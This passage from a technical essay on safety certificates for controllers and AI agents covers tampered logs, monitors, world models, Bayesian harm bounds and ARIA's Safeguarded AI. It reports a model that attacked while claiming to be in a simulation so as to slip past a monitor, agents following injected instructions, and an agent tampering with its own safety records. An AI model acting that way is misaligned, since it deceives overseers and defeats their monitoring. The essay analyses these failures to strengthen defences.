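Sasahara tested regularisation as a defence on a simulated inverted pendulum. Regularisation adds a penalty to the design problem so that the controller depends less on small details of the record. Researchers had developed it for random noise, and it doesn't by itself prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do. Designing for a worst-case noise bound does prove a limit, if the bound is wide enough to include the alteration. With a bound of 0.2 in the scalar example, the engineer would have concluded that a is between 0.9 and 1.3 and rejected u = −0.25x, but could have certified u = −0.4x. However, an attacker who can rewrite the log can make changes that exceed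 the bound. Digital signatures can protect a log after recording, but they don't protect against a tampered sensor.

Attackers can tamper with the logs of AI agents too. Suppose a write corrupts a shared file 3% of the time, and an attacker relabels all 300 harmful outcomes among 10,000 recorded writes as harmless. Baheri and Wei's method, with the settings from the earlier write example, would certify a risk of at most 14% over ten calls, but the real risk is 26%. Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident.

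Attackers can also alter what an agent reads during operation. Syed and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which a GPT-4 agent followed instructions hidden in its data in about a quarter of cases. If an agent has persistent memory, compromised information can also affect later sessions. A failure rate measured on ordinary documents doesn't apply to documents written by an attacker.

### Stating where the certificate applies

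The simplest remedy is to state the conditions under which a certificate holds and to stop relying on it elsewhere. Engineers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose extending the idea to language-model agents. Before an agent acts, a separate component would check whether the situation lies inside the domain and, if not, restrict the agent's plan or hand over to a human. Leaving the domain voids all later guarantees, even if the agent is physically capable of the task.

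The certificate can still be useful if the check sometimes fails to detect that the agent has left the domain. Suppose the risk inside the domain is at most 1%, the agent leaves the domain in 5% of runs, and the check misses one departure in ten. Missed departures then occur in 0.5% of runs, so even if they all lead to harm, the total risk is at most 1.5%, provided the fallback is safe.

California regulators similarly added a restriction on freeway driving to Waymo's permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A car can use a map to determine whether it is on a freeway. If the permit excluded only active construction zones, the car would have to recognise them, and the regulators doubt that it can do so reliably.

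Stating the conditions under which a certificate holds helps only if the system can measure them and they include everything that matters. These requirements are harder to meet for an agent in an office than for a car, because the domain Bensalem and colleagues describe also covers access rights, privacy and people's roles. They name settings with several agents and gradual drift out of the certified conditions as open problems.

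### Detecting departures

A monitor can check whether each step stays within the range the certificate allows. In the scalar example, the certificate for u = −0.4x allows a positive state x to move anywhere between 0.7x − 0.1 and 0.9x + 0.1. Suppose a is 1.3 and the motor has worn down to 60% of its strength. Without disturbances, the state then grows by 6% per step, but the monitor detects no violation until the state exceeds 0.625. It therefore raises the alarm in time if the unsafe states begin at 1, but not if they begin at 0.5.

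Developers typically monitor an AI agent with another AI model that reads its actions and reasoning. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads the reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Such failures may become more common, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

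Relying on a monitor also requires assuming that it observes the quantity that changed, that a safe response is still available when the alarm sounds, and that the agent's reasoning does not mislead it.

### Updating the certificate during operation

A controller can also revise its certificate as new measurements arrive. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car on a road with unknown friction. The controller updates a probability distribution over the friction while driving. It then computes Ψ, the probability of staying safe for the next T steps, averaged over that distribution.

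The user sets a minimum for Ψ, for example 95%. Each input then has to satisfy

expected next Ψ ≥ Ψ − α(Ψ − 0.95)

for some α between 0 and 1, taking each time step as one unit. If Ψ is 99% and α is 0.5, the input may lower it to 97% on average but no further. The closer Ψ comes to the minimum, the less it may fall. The theorem guarantees that if Ψ starts above 95% and every input satisfies the condition, the expected value of Ψ never drops below 95%. The controller only has to check one step ahead, which keeps the computation fast.

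The guarantee still assumes that the form of the equations is known, with only some parameters uncertain, and that an input satisfying the condition exists at every step. Most importantly, Ψ depends on the controller's beliefs. If the initial distribution gives ice a probability of zero, Bayesian updating keeps it at zero however much the tyres slip, and the computed 95% can be far from the real probability.

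In this system, a language model also translates the user's instructions into safe sets, initial beliefs and rules for updating them. It can later correct some mistakes using recorded performance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe set matches what the user meant. The theorem also limits the risk for each window of T steps separately, so the risk over the car's lifetime can be much higher than 5%.

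### Transferring a certificate to a similar system

If the new system resembles one that already has a certificate, the engineer may be able to adapt the old proof. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, start with a function b₁ that is zero or positive at the safe states of the old system. They match each state of the new system with the closest state of the old one and measure the remaining mismatch with a number s. The new certificate is

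b₂ = b₁(matched state) − φ(s)

where φ(s) is a safety margin that grows with the mismatch. The new system therefore has a smaller certified region.

The margin must be large enough to cover the differences in how the two systems move. In the simplest case, the mismatch shrinks at a rate of at least c_V s, the old certificate lets b₁ fall at a rate of at most c_b b₁, and the remaining error in the dynamics lowers b₁ at a rate of at most c_r s. A margin of the form φ(s) = ks then works if

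k ≥ c_r/(c_V − c_b).

With c_V = 3, c_b = 1 and c_r = 0.4, the smallest k is 0.2. If c_V is 1.1 instead, the smallest k rises to 4. If the mismatch shrinks no faster than b₁ can fall under the certificate, no margin of this form covers the error.

Bousias and colleagues assume that these rates are known, and their filter uses the equations of the new system. Their theorem can therefore move a certificate from a simplified drone model to a detailed one, but it can't show that a worn drone still matches its equations. If the new environment is unknown, the engineer has to assume a limit on the mismatch, just as when transferring a certificate from a simulator.

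### Certifying again

Sometimes the engineer has to collect new data and repeat the proof, and a repair doesn't replace this step. In November 2026, the California DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones", as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). This was even after Waymo had paused its freeway service in May because of similar incidents, made corrections, and gradually resumed service from late July.

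By the zero-failure bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures, without a car entering any of them, to show at 95% confidence that its cars enter at most one closure in 1,000. The three cars at the same closure would hardly count as three independent encounters.

Each later update restarts the count unless the engineer can prove that the update doesn't affect how the car handles closures, so a company that updates its software every few weeks may never finish the count. A certificate for a separate, unchanging safety filter needs renewal less often, but it still lapses when the roads, tools or people it describes change in ways it doesn't cover.

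## Can a learned world model extend guarantees to open-ended environments?

In the proofs so far, an engineer supplied the form of the environment, such as a linear equation, a dictionary of functions or a list of possible outcomes. Nobody can write such a description for a household or an economy, where new objects, people and programs keep appearing. Machine learning might produce one instead. A *world model* predicts what would happen after each action an agent could take, and a learned world model learns to make these predictions from data. If the model were good enough, an engineer could use it to prove an agent safe without describing the environment by hand.

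### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to build powerful AI systems around such proofs. Their design adds three components to the AI:

- **The world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **The safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

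The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier must approve everything it proposes before it takes effect. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own parts, and the specification would contain the rules of safe driving. Monitors would check during each trip whether the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a backup controller with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions would take over.

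Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4. Level 5 needs no model, because the proof covers every possible world. Such a proof is possible only for properties of the output alone, such as whether a mathematical argument is valid, because any property that depends on how the environment responds will fail in some possible world.

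The specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms like "harm" are hard to formalise, and that an AI strongly optimising for a measurable substitute may satisfy it and still cause harm.

### How the model represents uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. Where exact prediction is impossible, it should overestimate the range of outcomes.

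One approach is to keep many theories of the environment and weight each by how well it explains the data. The other, which they recommend for human behaviour, is to list possible behaviours without probabilities and prove that the controller is safe under all of them, as in the earlier example of a robot that can stop wherever a person steps out.

The size of that set determines how useful the system is. Suppose a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop before a person 3 m away could reach it. If people move at up to 2 m/s, the robot can travel at up to 2 m/s. If they might run at 8 m/s, it can travel at only about 0.7 m/s.

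The world model may still be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, that is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula assumes ε is known. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations that have never occurred before, so the model's past accuracy is weak evidence for the value of ε.

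### Bounding harm with plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop the approach with weighted theories in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each theory assigns a probability to every possible record of observations and a probability of harm to every action. Each theory also starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the theory gave the data, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

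A safety filter could average the theories' predictions, but a dangerous theory with a small weight would then hardly count. Bengio and colleagues use the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. A theory is plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds for every action at every step:

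P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the maximum of P(harm under τ) over all plausible theories τ

The condition is that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

The proof works because data from the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, so the theory probably stays in the plausible set. The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent can choose its actions in response to earlier results.

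For example, suppose an agent has a tool that writes to shared files, and the engineer considers two theories. Each write corrupts a file with probability 1% under the mild theory and 10% under the dangerous theory. The dangerous theory has a prior weight of 20%, and δ is 5%, so α must be below 1%, and the engineer chooses 0.9%. Each harmless write multiplies the odds of the dangerous theory by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91.

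| Harmless writes recorded | Weight of the dangerous theory | Average predicted risk per write | Bound from plausible theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 34 | 0.97% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 35 | 0.88% | 1.1% | 1% |

After 35 harmless writes, the dangerous theory is no longer plausible and the bound drops to 1%. If the dangerous theory is true, the probability of 35 harmless writes in a row is 2.5%, which is within the permitted 5%. A single corrupted file would multiply the odds of the dangerous theory by ten, and it would take about 24 more harmless writes to offset that.

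The data reduced the bound from 10% to 1%, but the engineer assumed that one of the two theories is true. If writes corrupt files 30% of the time, the dangerous theory eventually gets almost all the weight because it is closer to the truth, and the bound settles at 10%.

The prior also determines what the filter does when the data don't distinguish between theories. Suppose the two theories differ only about deletes, and the log contains none. Their weights never change, so the filter keeps using the dangerous theory's prediction for deletes. This is as cautious as Baheri and Wei's treatment of unrecorded actions. But if the dangerous theory started with a weight of 0.5%, an α of 0.9% would exclude it before the first observation. An engineer who wants protection in that case has to set α below 0.025%.

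With a realistic number of theories, α becomes tiny. If a million theories start with equal weight, α must be below one in 20 million, so a theory counts as plausible until the data make it extremely unlikely.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. For δ = 5%, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a large α, the filter usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, which has no such guarantee.

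The method can also apply to an agent that tampers with its own safety records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. As long as the recording works, no data can distinguish them, so both stay plausible if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper.

Nobody can compute these weights exactly for a model of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues propose approximating them with neural networks, but correcting for the networks' errors is an open problem. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

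### Safety filters inside a learned model

Robots already use learned world models. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built safety filters for robots that receive camera images and some readings of their own position. The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to compress each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and to predict how actions change it.
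2. Train a classifier to recognise latent states in which a failure has already happened, such as sweets lying on the table.
3. Use reinforcement learning on the model's predictions to estimate from which latent states the robot can still avoid failure. The filter by Pandya and colleagues for language-model agents rests on the same kind of estimate.
4. During operation, replace any action whose predicted outcome has too low an estimate.

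They first tried this on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where an exact controller can guarantee safety, the learned controller avoided the obstacle in 240. A controller trained with access to the true state and dynamics avoided it in 246.

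The other two tasks have no exact solution for comparison. In one, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. In the other, a real arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Its controller had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag.

| Task | Runs per condition | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
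| Lifting the block | 50 | 36% | 20% |
| Lifting the bag | 15 | 73% | 27% |

In three of the four remaining spills, only one Skittle fell out. The same filter did not impede a well-trained controller. It also worked with bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer.

These results show that the filter helps, but they don't prove any safety property. The car hit the obstacle from 10 starting states where a collision was avoidable. Even if future runs resemble the recorded ones, four spills in 15 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run spill rate of about 51%. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value estimate can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution of step 3 would guarantee safety only inside the learned model. Such a model is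 at level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

### What can be proved about such filters?

A model learned from incomplete data can make states look more dangerous or safer than they are. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the car's training data, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) report the opposite error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region, and when the model had to predict such a trip, the imagined car jumped out of the region to a safe place.

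Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. They set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, which guarantees that most transitions like those in the training data will fall below it, limiting false alarms. This doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar dangers will exceed the threshold, because the calibration data contain none and the networks could all agree on the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead applies adaptive conformal prediction to the gap between each prediction and what the robot then observes, so the filter becomes more cautious only after an error.

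Bounding how often a safety filter accepts unsafe actions requires examples of unsafe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how to calibrate a filter on recorded actions that turned out to be unsafe. If new unsafe actions are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the filter accepts each with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, the conformal minimum is still 19 calibration cases, but here all 19 must be unsafe. The bound holds however poor the world model is. Extending it to a bound on leaving the safe region also requires a backup controller that actually keeps the system safe after every refusal.

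The bound covers only one step, so a long task would need a much smaller δ and many more unsafe examples.

A poor world model makes the filter refuse too much. If the model gives the same latent state to a ball that will hit a block and to one that will miss it, any filter based on that latent state must stop both balls to stop the first. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and measure the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe transitions must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. In their navigation task, a separate network trained only to recognise danger had the smallest share, and its filter let the robot reach the most goals.

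### Can the world be modelled well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. A proof about a spacecraft's software can rule out programming errors, but it doesn't cover a broken transistor or an unexpected gust during landing. These critics also consider the most serious threats from AI far too complex to model. Someone would have to simulate a human body and measure its initial state in great detail to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, and would have to know who will read a message and what they will do with it to predict whether it will mislead people. Critics therefore expect rough estimates of risk at best, not strong guarantees.

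Supporters reply that many useful guarantees require much less. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of approved sequences. The proof would then cover only the check and the machine's resistance to tampering, and biologists would still be responsible for the list.

Another reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A rule based on this would reject some useful gene therapies, which supporters accept for the sake of caution. It would also miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin, unless the specification included those.

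Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. People may also be unable to inspect the AI's own world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit so that outsiders can challenge them.

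Proofs about software are the least controversial, because the rules that govern a program are already written down. Even these proofs depend on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

Supporters generally concede that the approach does not suit chatbots or tasks that depend on what particular individuals will do. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) identifies a further gap in current learned models. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety argument has to establish how a drop in visibility would affect a particular car, which requires knowledge of causes as well as correlations.

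### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple set up the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

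ARIA changed that plan in late 2025, cancelling the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Existing projects continue, including one on the supply of medicines.

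In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and to let models combine probabilities with uncertainty that isn't expressed as probabilities. The programme ends in late 2027.

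ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to failed attempts at modelling physical systems, so the change is not evidence that the critics are right. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question the two sides disagree on.

### What evidence would change minds?

Both sides accept that a proof covers a model and not the world. They disagree about whether a model of a physical or social system can allow for enough possibilities to include what really happens and still let the AI do useful work. They also disagree about whether guarantees for narrow tasks would significantly reduce the largest risks from AI.

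The first disagreement can be tested. Before deploying a physical system that people use every day, a developer could publish a certificate for it that includes its assumptions and a limit on the failure rate. If the limit were one failure in 1,000 runs, about 3,000 independent runs without a failure would support it, as with the freeway closures. Ten or more failures in 3,000 runs would have a probability of only about 0.1% if the limit were correct.

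Critics would have reason to reconsider if several such certificates held up for years, including under attack, while the systems remained useful. Repeated failures from causes the models left out would count against the supporters' view, as would models that became safe only by forbidding most useful actions. A verified firewall would be valuable but would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already expect proofs about software to work.

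The second disagreement depends on which threats matter most. Verified software and approved lists for DNA synthesisers could block some of the ways an AI might cause a catastrophe. They would do little against an AI that causes harm mainly by persuading people, and neither side has proposed a model of persuasion that could support a proof.
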